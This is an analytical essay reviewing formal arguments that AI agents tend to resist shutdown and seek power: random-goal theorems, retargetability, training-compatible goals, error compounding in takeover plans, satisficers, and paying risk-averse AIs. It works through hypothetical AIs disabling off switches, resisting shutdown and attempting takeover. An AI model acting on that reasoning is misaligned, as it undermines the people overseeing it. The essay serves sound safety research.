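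Relabelling lets Tarsney compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the prediction. He gives an example with three outcomes. Going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of the first, a 1/3 chance of the second and a 1/6 chance of the third. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power. Yet the agent is no more likely to go down than up, because it goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, goes down if it has the opposite preference, and is equally likely to have either preference. The extra lottery doesn't change this, since it only offers more to agents that would have gone down anyway.

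Tarsney uses these results to support several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists has exactly one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it could get that same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death under inclusion, and usually more. Information that an agent can get without giving anything up can't shrink its choices either, because the agent can always ignore it. Gallow's complaint about birthday candles, that anything with no downside is trivially useful, seems to apply here. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary but points out that if A beats B under interiority, the agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach A. This is a real but modest prediction, since the theorem doesn't settle how large a risk.

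A more serious limit is that hardly any real choice satisfies inclusion or interiority. Taking a job, starting a company and staying at home each close off something that the others leave open. Tarsney proves that no score for power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one the agent will choose.

His proof works with three or more outcomes. In an example with four, an agent in one position can veto an outcome, which leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the other position, it can boost an outcome to a chance of 1/2, which leaves the other three with a 1/6 chance each. If the agent is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 to it and one worth 0, the veto guarantees it a value of 1, while the boost gives it only 5/6. If it is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, the veto gives it 1/3 and the boost gives it 1/2.

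Nearly all random agents choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both cases, so ranking either option above the other fails in one case, and ranking them equal fails in both. Whether protection against disaster or a chance at something wonderful counts as more power depends on what the agent wants. Some comparisons avoid this problem, notably those between near-absolute power and almost anything else, but in general we can't measure power first and then predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals we don't know.

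An agent can also have power in this sense without having power over anyone. Tarsney imagines friends who all want mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, but who would each agree to anything else one of the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to become partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, as the danger argument assumes, but he leaves it to others to prove when power becomes rivalrous.

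### Random desires without a preference for survival

Gallow also studies an agent with random goals, a superintelligence he calls Sia, but comes to a more sceptical conclusion. He gives each way things might turn out, which he calls a world, a number for how much Sia desires it. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that the actual number is as likely to be above that expectation as the same amount below it, and that Sia's desire for one world carries no information about her desire for another.

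Sia is therefore as likely to prefer one act as another whenever their expected consequences differ. For every set of desires she might have, there is an equally likely opposite set, in which the worlds she valued above the average are valued equally far below it, and vice versa. This reverses her preference between the two acts. For example, she is as likely to prefer shutdown to a particular plan for staying alive as she is to prefer the plan.

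This is consistent with the example in which an AI stays on three times in four. Shutdown is equally likely to rank above or below any one of the three other outcomes, but the AI shuts down only if shutdown ranks above all three. Gallow finds the same effect once Sia has more than two options, and it produces three biases.

The most surprising bias is towards acts that leave less to chance, which Gallow proves for desires that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The value to Sia of an act with an uncertain result is an average of several random values, and averages tend to be middling, so such an act is seldom the best on offer. Gallow measures the effect by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin flip and 0.5 for four equally likely results. The higher the number, the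 more likely Sia is to choose the act. The differences can be small. In one example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources or improving technology should leave less to chance. Improving her own mind might leave more, since she can't be sure what a cleverer version of herself would decide.

Sia also tends to keep later choices open. Suppose she sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. On the first day she compares that day's prize with the best of the rest. With four equally promising prizes she waits three times out of four, and with a hundred she almost always waits. Gallow shows that she is biased towards waiting whether she commits to a plan at the start or reconsiders every day.

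The remaining bias, towards preserving her desires, comes from the same calculation. If Sia changes her desires, her later self will choose prize a. If she keeps them, she can choose a or b. She therefore compares one world in which she has changed with the better of two in which she hasn't. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be the one she values most, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

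Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival or resources as such, and he uses Russian roulette to show why. Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Since playing leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play. The case proves that a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. But it is an odd case, because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing left to decide. In ordinary life, agents who survive go on to make further choices, so the same bias would favour survival. He has no probabilities for the kinds of decision Sia might face, so his results don't settle how often survival and later choices go together.

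Even strong biases may not point towards disaster. Gallow suggests that a world without people might give Sia fewer choices to make, because other agents keep forcing decisions on her. An act can also be more likely than each of its alternatives without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but probably won't say either. Tarsney thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about how much risk is acceptable, but a figure like 50 per cent would have to be based on something other than random goals.

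Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow allows his agent, Sia, to care about how a result comes about. If she most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she might dislike taking a break to turn humanity into computers, and he thinks we shouldn't rule this out. But then being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and she might prefer to be dead. Tarsney's argument for survival fails in this case because it assumes that a surviving agent can bring about any outcome that its death would. The argument works for an agent that cares only about the final number of paperclips. Which conclusion applies therefore depends on whether the agent cares only about the end result or also about what it does to get there.

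### When outcomes resemble each other

A common objection to Gallow's model is that it treats Sia's desires for similar worlds as independent. Real goals respond to features that many worlds share, so an agent that values one world highly will usually value similar worlds highly too. For example, anyone who would enjoy a day at the beach would enjoy the same day with one more grain of sand.

This objection doesn't change the even odds between any two acts, as long as every set of desires still has an equally likely mirror image. With more options it matters a great deal, and whether it weakens or strengthens the case for survival depends on which outcomes are alike. In the four-outcome example, if the three outcomes of staying on are so alike that any agent would value them the same, they count as one outcome, and the AI stays on only half the time. Suppose instead that one of the three is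 almost indistinguishable from shutdown, because the AI stays on but sits idle. If every agent values these two the same, no goal gives the AI a reason to prefer shutdown, and two goals in three give it a reason to stay on.

The same issue came up in the comments on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the online draft of Gallow's paper. A reader described a world in which an agent has a million steps to act and can spend early ones on gaining technology or resources, which give it more control later. The reader expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that he didn't know, because more plans might begin that way, which would favour them, but they might also be less predictable, which would count against them. The reader then accepted that a particular list of a million small changes to the world is as likely to be preferred as a particular list that starts with improving technology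 and continues with 999,999 larger changes, but still expected that the best of all the possible lists would almost always start with improving technology. To remove both of Gallow's effects, the reader proposed making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

A small example shows that the answer depends on whether the agent values similar outcomes similarly. An agent stands at zero on a line and has two days. It can move one step left or right each day, ending at −2, 0 or 2. Or it can spend the first day building a machine that lets it move ten steps on the second, ending at −10 or 10. If its values for the five endings are independent, the best ending requires the machine only two times in five. But if it values nearby places almost equally, −2, 0 and 2 count as roughly one ending, while −10 and 10 still count as two, so the machine is the better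 choice about two times in three. The reader's confidence is therefore reasonable if goals vary smoothly across similar worlds, as they do in the reader's own model. Under Gallow's independence assumption, reaching further helps only if it also means reaching more endings.

Gallow accepts that objections should target the probability distribution over desires, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. This is hard to answer because no theorem about random goals establishes which distribution training produces.

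### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad uses his Dreamland case to apply the problem of similar outcomes to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, where the agent does only harmless internal work, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in the network to any other, but it can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The options theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If the four-outcome example had ten dream states in place of shutdown, the best outcome would be a dream state ten times in thirteen.

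He thinks this leaves defenders with an unattractive choice. If they accept the result, they must also accept that engineers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that one dream is much like another, they give up the method of counting states, which was their reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

Defenders can accept part of the second option by counting only the differences that are likely to affect how well an agent achieves its goals. A coffee robot gets no coffee in any of the dream states, so a million of them are worth no more to it than one, while outcomes in the outside world differ in how much coffee they contain. Counted this way, both shutdown and Dreamland are poor choices for an agent with goals about the outside world. But this conclusion depends on a premise about what AI systems will want,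 and the proof was supposed to work without one. The premise is plausible for systems that companies build to get things done in the world, so Dreamland is a better objection to counting states than to the claim that such systems would have a reason to stay on.

Thorstad also questions whether it matters what an agent would do if its values were rearranged. Suppose an AI gets a reward only for being switched off. Most ways of moving that reward to another state would give the AI a reason to stay on, but with its actual values it lets people switch it off. The number of rearrangements that favour staying on is relevant to real systems only if an AI with good values could easily have ended up with the rearranged ones.

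Thorstad uses himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values would make a crime his best choice, which is three in four, as in the shutdown example. This doesn't mean that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, or that his chance would rise if he thought of more crimes, because his upbringing didn't assign values to actions at random. He argues that training doesn't either, and that an AI with a reasonable but imperfect ability to learn values would not easily end up preferring to disempower humanity over being switched off.

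Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and they accept in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is the premise that alignment is difficult, which the theorems don't prove.

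## Does the argument survive if the AI makes mistakes?

The theorems about ideal agents assume an AI that always finds the best plan, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to trained, imperfect systems for later work. Turner and Tadepalli partly extended the argument in 2022, showing that an agent can tend towards power without choosing perfectly, or even well, as long as changing its goal can change where it ends up. They call this property retargetability.

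Their simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost catches him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, in some order. There are six possible orders, and being caught has each value in two of them. The table gives his chance of escaping the ghost under four ways of choosing an ending.

| How he chooses | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Average |
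|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best ending | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Usually the best, with occasional lapses | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 67% |
| Any ending at random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always the worst ending | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

In the row with lapses, Pac-Man picks each ending with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so better endings are more likely but never certain. All four rows have the same average, including the one where he always picks the ending he likes least.

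The theorem generalises this. A decision rule takes in settings, such as a reward function, and produces a probability for each outcome. Suppose whenever the settings make the rule favour a small set of outcomes, there are n ways of rearranging them that make it favour a larger set instead, and these rearrangements never produce the same settings twice. Then at least n settings make the rule favour the larger set for every one that makes it favour the smaller. In the Pac-Man case, n is 2 because we can swap the ghost's value with the cherry's or with the apple's.

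Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. Such rules include taking the best of a few randomly sampled plans, picking at random from the top tenth of plans, and satisficing by picking at random among the options that are good enough. The proof does not cover a rule that always produces the same choice, whatever its settings.

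The new theorem removes the objection that the old ones were only about perfect agents. But it is still about most settings, and designers don't pick settings at random, so Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorems to apply to the later ones too.

### Picking a destination and turning the wheel

The effect of mistakes depends on where they happen. In the earlier example with four outcomes, one of them shutdown, a perfect agent with random goals stays on 75 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent knows which outcome it wants but takes the wrong first step 20 per cent of the time. It stays on if it wants to and takes the right step, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, or if it wants to shut down but takes the wrong step, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The total is 65 per cent. At an error rate of 50 per cent, the total would be 50 per cent.

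An AI could ignore its goal, pick one of the four outcomes at random, and bring it about without a mistake. It would stay on 75 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the perfect agent.

In this example, the 75 per cent comes from counting outcomes, and any rule that distinguishes outcomes only by their values will reflect that count. This gives the argument some support, because an AI can be very bad at judging what serves its goal and still tend to stay on. But it also makes the figure weaker evidence about intelligent agents, because an agent with no purpose produces the same figure.

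Optimising makes a difference once staying on carries a penalty. At the earlier penalty of 0.5, a perfect agent resists shutdown for only about 27 per cent of random goals, while the random chooser ignores the penalty and still stays on 75 per cent of the time. Errors therefore don't always make an agent safer.

The random chooser, however, is foolish only about which outcome to pursue, and it carries out its choice flawlessly. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination, and they show why the difference matters with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts on a platform with five possible moves. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only move that doesn't kill him. A player who picks moves at random then dies four times in five. A player who picks at random among all the screens he could reach a thousand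 steps later will usually survive, because most of those screens require him to be alive. The counting theorem applies to both players, and it predicts that the first will usually die and the second will usually survive. It therefore supports the danger argument only for agents whose settings steer final outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli say that they find retargetability over single actions less concerning.

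They then note that DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the game's first room, so changing which items the programmers reward can't send the player elsewhere. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would be more retargetable. If one of those rooms contains a sword and the first room contains only a key, a player that stays put because keys are worth more will leave for the sword once the two rewards are swapped. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at searching the game, should be even more retargetable.

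Turner and Tadepalli argue this semi-formally and didn't run the algorithms to measure it. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. They also explain that the agents of 2022 weren't dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. On this account, an incompetent AI might have a goal that power would help it achieve but be unable to gain power, so people would be protected only while it kept making mistakes.

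### Goals that fit the training

A real system gets its goal, if it has one, from training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the counting results still hold for goals learned this way. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was the best possible. Training rules out every other goal but can't distinguish between those in the set.

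Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun, where it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it knew in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards its goal assigns to these unfamiliar states, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. Suppose there are n places the agent could keep revisiting, and its goal makes shutdown the best choice. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, so that reward must be higher than the reward at any of the n places. If we swap it with the reward at one of them, the agent can collect the higher reward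 repeatedly, and staying on becomes better. Each goal that makes shutdown the best choice therefore has n counterparts that make staying on better, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n out of n + 1 of the goals, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such places.

To simplify, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent is patient enough to care about repeated rewards. They also assume that no reward is negative. An agent that expected repeated losses might prefer to be shut down, and the swapping argument would fail. The new situation must be completely cut off from the old ones, though most new situations resemble familiar ones in some way. Finally, they assume that training picks the agent's goal at random from the compatible set.

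That last assumption is the hardest to accept, and CoinRun counts against it. By Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the compatible set contains goals with every possible preference about levels where the coin is somewhere else. An agent with a goal drawn at random from this set would have no reason to run to the end of such a level, yet the real agent ran there. Training seems to have extended its old habits to the new levels in a fairly regular way, unlike a random draw.

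Defenders can answer that they don't need the theorem to predict where the agent goes, only that it will have some use for staying on. This is plausible for an agent trained to get things done, since few habits it could carry over from training would favour shutdown. But the argument then depends on a claim about what training produces, and the proportion n/(n + 1) adds little.

Turner now rejects this use of the theorems more firmly than most critics. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli already warned that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get the reward. In a later memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) writes that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking, and he describes both of his papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He explains that in most modern methods, the reward controls how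 strongly each piece of experience changes the network, reinforcing whatever the network was doing at the time. Neither this process nor the mathematics of optimal agents establishes whether the network comes to represent a goal and pursue it.

The memo mainly criticises a different counting argument, about AI systems that secretly scheme against their developers, but it includes an example by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that also applies here. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the other sums wrong, so someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new problems. In practice, such networks do learn to generalise. Counting the goals or functions that fit the training is therefore a poor way to predict which one training will find.

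This is a good reason to stop treating n/(n + 1) as a probability for trained systems, but it isn't a reason to think they won't seek power, and Turner doesn't claim otherwise. His memo explicitly leaves out systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on the results it achieves, until it pursues outcomes in all sorts of circumstances, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster by default.

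### Fifty steps without a slip

Mistakes in carrying out a plan are a bigger problem for the argument than mistakes in choosing one, because they compound. If a plan has N steps that must all succeed, and each fails independently with probability e, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. With no chance to recover from errors, a 50-step plan succeeds about 61 per cent of the time if the error rate is 1 per cent per step, and about 8 per cent of the time if the rate is 5 per cent.

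These numbers are values of p, the chance of success, in the cost-benefit condition. In the earlier numerical example, a bid for power was worthwhile if p was above about 37 per cent. For a 50-step bid, that requires an error rate below about 2 per cent per step, so an agent with a 1 per cent error rate should make the bid and an agent with a 5 per cent rate shouldn't.

Short plans are much less sensitive to errors. The coffee robot can raise its chance of delivering the coffee from 0.90 to 0.99 by disabling its off switch first. If each step of the tampering has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the delivery, tampering is worthwhile only if it takes nine steps or fewer. At 5 per cent per step, it is worthwhile only if it takes one. It therefore takes a much lower error rate to rule out an elaborate scheme than to rule out flipping a switch, so errors weaken the catastrophe claim more than the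 claim that an AI would resist being turned off.

AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord took this as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In the same data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. On twelve-hour tasks they still succeeded more than 20 per cent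 of the time, well above what a constant failure rate would predict. They may have been better at fixing their mistakes, or the data may have mixed people of different ability.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar geometric decline in tests of nine models. On tasks that weren't trivial for a model, its reliability per step never reached 100 per cent. The decline was steepest on a cipher task, where one misapplied edit makes all later results wrong, even if the model's subsequent reasoning is sound.

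Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him concluding that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on, which is what we might expect if they were learning to recover from mistakes. But Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a constant error rate of 1 per cent per step on half its tasks and 5 per cent on the other half. Its average success rate is about 34 per cent at 50 steps and 19 per cent at 100. If every task had the same constant error rate, a 34 per cent success rate at 50 steps would fall to about 12 per cent at 100. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, but only because it fails most of the difficult tasks early.

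Zhao tries to distinguish the two explanations by checking how often repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome. For five frontier models in an older METR dataset, the results are evidence against a steady or falling failure rate, under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In a newer dataset, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. So it is still unclear whether agents become more or less reliable as they get further into a task.

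### Catching the mistakes

One reply to the 50-step calculation is that a capable agent notices and repairs its mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes on 5 per cent of steps but repairs four out of five of them, its effective error rate is 1 per cent and its chance of completing the plan rises from 8 to 61 per cent. If it repairs 49 out of 50, the chance is about 95 per cent.

Current agents can recover from some mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with failed runs by a later model and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled in messier settings without clear feedback. In *AgentRewind* (2026), Zhuang, Chen and colleagues raised success rates by saving checkpoints, so that an agent could return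 to an earlier state and try again with what it had learned.

Recovery is much less dependable when the agent has to rely on its own judgement. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. In the survey's assessment, completing long tasks depends less and less on the model and more on the software around it that catches failures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their own past errors, and that telling them to check their work doesn't fully solve the problem. Showing them less of their history helped, at least on a task where they didn't need to remember much.

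None of these weaknesses looks permanent. METR found in 2025 that the length of task agents could complete was doubling about every seven months, which in Ord's model means that their failure rate was halving just as fast. If an agent starts with a 5 per cent chance of failing at each step, three halvings would raise its chance of completing a 50-step plan from 8 to about 73 per cent in less than two years. METR has since measured faster progress. Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep making agents more reliable, because the errors that would stop an agent from carrying out a long plan to seize power also stop it from finishing a long engineering project.

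Mistakes are harder to undo in a bid for power than in an engineering project. Zhuang and colleagues' checkpoints restore the agent's memory and an environment that the software controls, but they can't make an owner forget that she caught her robot tampering with its off switch. An agent working against people can repair only the mistakes that they don't notice or can't act on in time, so its error rate in a bid for power may stay well above its rate in ordinary work.

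If nobody notices an agent's failed attempts, it can keep trying. A plan with an 8 per cent chance of success has about a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Random errors therefore protect people best when people watch for failed attempts and respond to them. An agent that makes errors may also overrate its chances and try anyway, and even a failed attempt can do harm.

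### When the mistake is in the goal

All these calculations assume that mistakes make the agent fail at what it is trying to do, but a mistake in the goal itself does not stop the agent from achieving that goal. The CoinRun agent ran, jumped and reached the end of the level competently, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. If an agent has the wrong goal and a 50-step plan, cutting its error rate per step from 5 to 1 per cent raises the chance that it achieves that goal from 8 to 61 per cent.

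Random mistakes are also easier to find than a mistaken goal. If we run an agent twice and the results differ, we know that at least one run went wrong. But two runs with the same mistaken goal may agree perfectly, in which case comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

Thorstad describes two ways training can produce such a goal. The designers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent meant to keep tomatoes watered was scored on how many dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Or the designers may reward the right thing and the agent may still learn a different goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

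Thorstad doesn't think examples like these come close to supporting the catastrophe claim. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has a mistaken goal, but nobody needs to fear it. To threaten humanity as a whole, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care about something else so much that it outweighed this loss. Thorstad also expects mistakes in the goal to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

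He is right that the tomato and chest agents were very simple and couldn't know what their designers wanted, and GPT-4o plainly did know. But its answer is evidence of what it understands and how it responds in conversation, and only weak evidence of what a system would do midway through a long task where the objectionable step was less obvious. Understanding what people want removes one source of mistaken goals, but it helps with the rest only if training also makes the system act on that understanding. Skill at carrying out plans, by contrast, will improve whether or not the goal is right.

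## What if the AI only wants enough?

A limit on what an AI wants could stay in place however capable the AI became, whereas errors protect people only until engineers remove them. An AI might have a fixed target, accept anything good enough, value each further gain less than the last, or care only about the next hour. Such limits usually lower G in the cost-benefit condition, the AI's gain from a successful bid for power. But they don't all lower it enough, and with a fixed target, G may never reach zero.

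### A million paperclips

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a larger version of his example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Programmers try to restrain an AI by asking it for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible. The AI may have miscounted, or its memories may be false, so it can keep turning resources into better scales, cameras and computers to check the count.

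Suppose the AI is 0.999 sure it has succeeded, and that counting the clips more carefully and replacing any missing ones would make it 0.9999 sure. An AI that maximises its probability of success gains 0.0009 from the recount. It has no other goal to weigh against that gain, so it counts again even if this uses the output of a power station. The next round gains 0.00009, so it does that too. All the further rounds together gain less than 0.001, yet this AI would use any amount of resources on them.

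An AI that is content with a 0.95 probability of success would have stopped before the first recount. An AI that treats resources as a cost would also stop fairly soon. If success is worth $1,000 to it, the first recount is worth 90 cents and the next is worth 9 cents, and it stops once a recount costs more than it is worth. But it has to count other people's resources as a cost too, or it will use theirs instead. Bostrom allows for both cases, since he expects the AI to carry on only if it lacks a special kind of motivation and its goal doesn't penalise plans with very wide effects.

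A deadline also helps, because recounting raises the chance of success only while the AI can still replace missing clips. If the order is for a million clips by six o'clock, nothing the AI does after six can change whether it succeeded, so another count is worthless. Before six, it still has a reason to count the clips and guard them.

Even an AI that cares only about its probability of success may have a reason not to seize resources. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, acquiring them takes time and may provoke a response. Suppose the AI could do its recount by seizing a data centre, with a probability r that people respond by destroying the clips. Its chance of success is then 0.9999 × (1 − r), which is higher than 0.999 only if r is below about 0.09 per cent. Bostrom's argument holds for a quiet recount with the factory's own cameras. It holds for a recount that takes over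 the planet only if people pose almost no threat to the AI's success, or if they threaten the clips anyway and taking over would remove the threat.

### Choosing among plans that are good enough

The economist Herbert Simon called accepting what is good enough "satisficing". *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that reaching the target changes what the agent does next, so satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimising with less computation. The paper also finds that an agent using a simple satisficing learning rule never settles down if its target is too high. A target therefore restrains a satisficer only if it is reachable, which is why the coffee robot tampers with its switch if it needs a 95 per cent chance of success.

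An easy target doesn't make a satisficer safe either, because an extreme plan can be good enough too. Suppose an AI can think of 1,000 plans for a task. Ten involve seizing control of something, and each of these works 99.9 per cent of the time. Of the other 990, 190 work at least 90 per cent of the time. Ten of those 190 work at least 99 per cent of the time, but none reaches 99.9. If the AI picks at random among acceptable plans, a threshold of 90 per cent gives it a 5 per cent chance of picking a plan that seizes control. At 99 per cent the chance is one half, and at 99.9 per cent it is certain to pick one.

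Other ways of choosing among acceptable plans give different results. An AI that takes the plan that uses the fewest resources might never seize anything, while one that takes the most reliable plan is a maximiser again. If an AI takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, its safety depends on the order in which it thinks of them. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem covers satisficers that choose by expected utility alone, but not those that also prefer plans with small effects. Calling an AI a satisficer therefore leaves out how it chooses among acceptable plans, which is the part of its design that matters most for safety. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project that goes further and tries to do without a utility function.

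### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thought that satisficers might not stay satisficers. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an AI that is content once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine, for instance because it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximiser with the same utility function U always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So, writing E for the expected value,

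E(U, if a maximiser of U is at work) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U is at work).

If a satisficer could reach its target through a complicated strategy, it could also rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self. This may be easier for an AI that can modify its own code. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have been exceptionally good at forbidding such rewriting.

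The title of Armstrong's post claims more than the inequality proves. The inequality implies that a satisficer would accept rewriting itself whenever it would accept its own strategy, but not that it would prefer to rewrite itself. A reader made this objection, and Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might fail to reach the target.

Another reader gave a case where it does fail. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

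But Sally only needs to hold herself to one decision. If she could choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the nine clips and wouldn't have to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a planner would behave like a maximiser anyway. That is true in Sally's case because only the best plan reaches nine. With a target of 8.5, both plans would be acceptable, and she would choose between them in her usual way. So a satisficer may have to act like a maximiser when its target is only just within reach.

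Another commenter noticed an odd feature of Armstrong's version of satisficing. Because the target applies to the average, a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 paperclips passes, since it averages ten. An agent that values paperclips only up to nine would value that gamble at just 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, and would much prefer nine clips for certain. It would be foolish to replace itself with a paperclip maximiser, which would take the gamble. But this agent still maximises its own capped value, so it has Bostrom's reason to keep checking that it really has nine.

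Armstrong tried requiring a satisficer to keep its expected utility above the target in future as well. He found that it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

A satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to do its work, and the helper might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had enough. This seems more worrying than self-rewriting, since the satisficer doesn't need access to its own code and loses nothing it cares about if the helper continues. But a helper that alarms people may get itself and its maker shut down before the work is finished. One commenter expected satisficers to make modest demands for a similar reason.

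### Paying an AI that has a ceiling

The agent that values no more than nine paperclips has a bounded utility function, so no outcome can be worth more to it than some fixed amount. Its utility stops rising abruptly at nine, but utility can also level off gradually. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources in this second way, so that even a system with the wrong goals would prefer a modest payment it is likely to get over a takeover that is less likely to succeed.

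The proposal uses the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Having nothing is worth 0, having $100 is worth about 0.63, and having the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1. If the AI has nothing and thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe, rebelling is worth 0.50. If it also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people would honour a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.50 when x is greater than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. On the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only if it were promised about 98 per cent of the universe.

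Forethought calculates that $394 is equivalent to a wage of roughly ten cents a day. Payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in taking over. If it puts its chance of taking over at 99 per cent and its chance of being paid at 95 per cent, no sum is large enough, because even an infinite payment would have an expected value of only 0.95, compared with 0.99 for attempting a takeover. Payment therefore suits AIs that might fail to take over, and Forethought hopes to use their help in aligning stronger ones.

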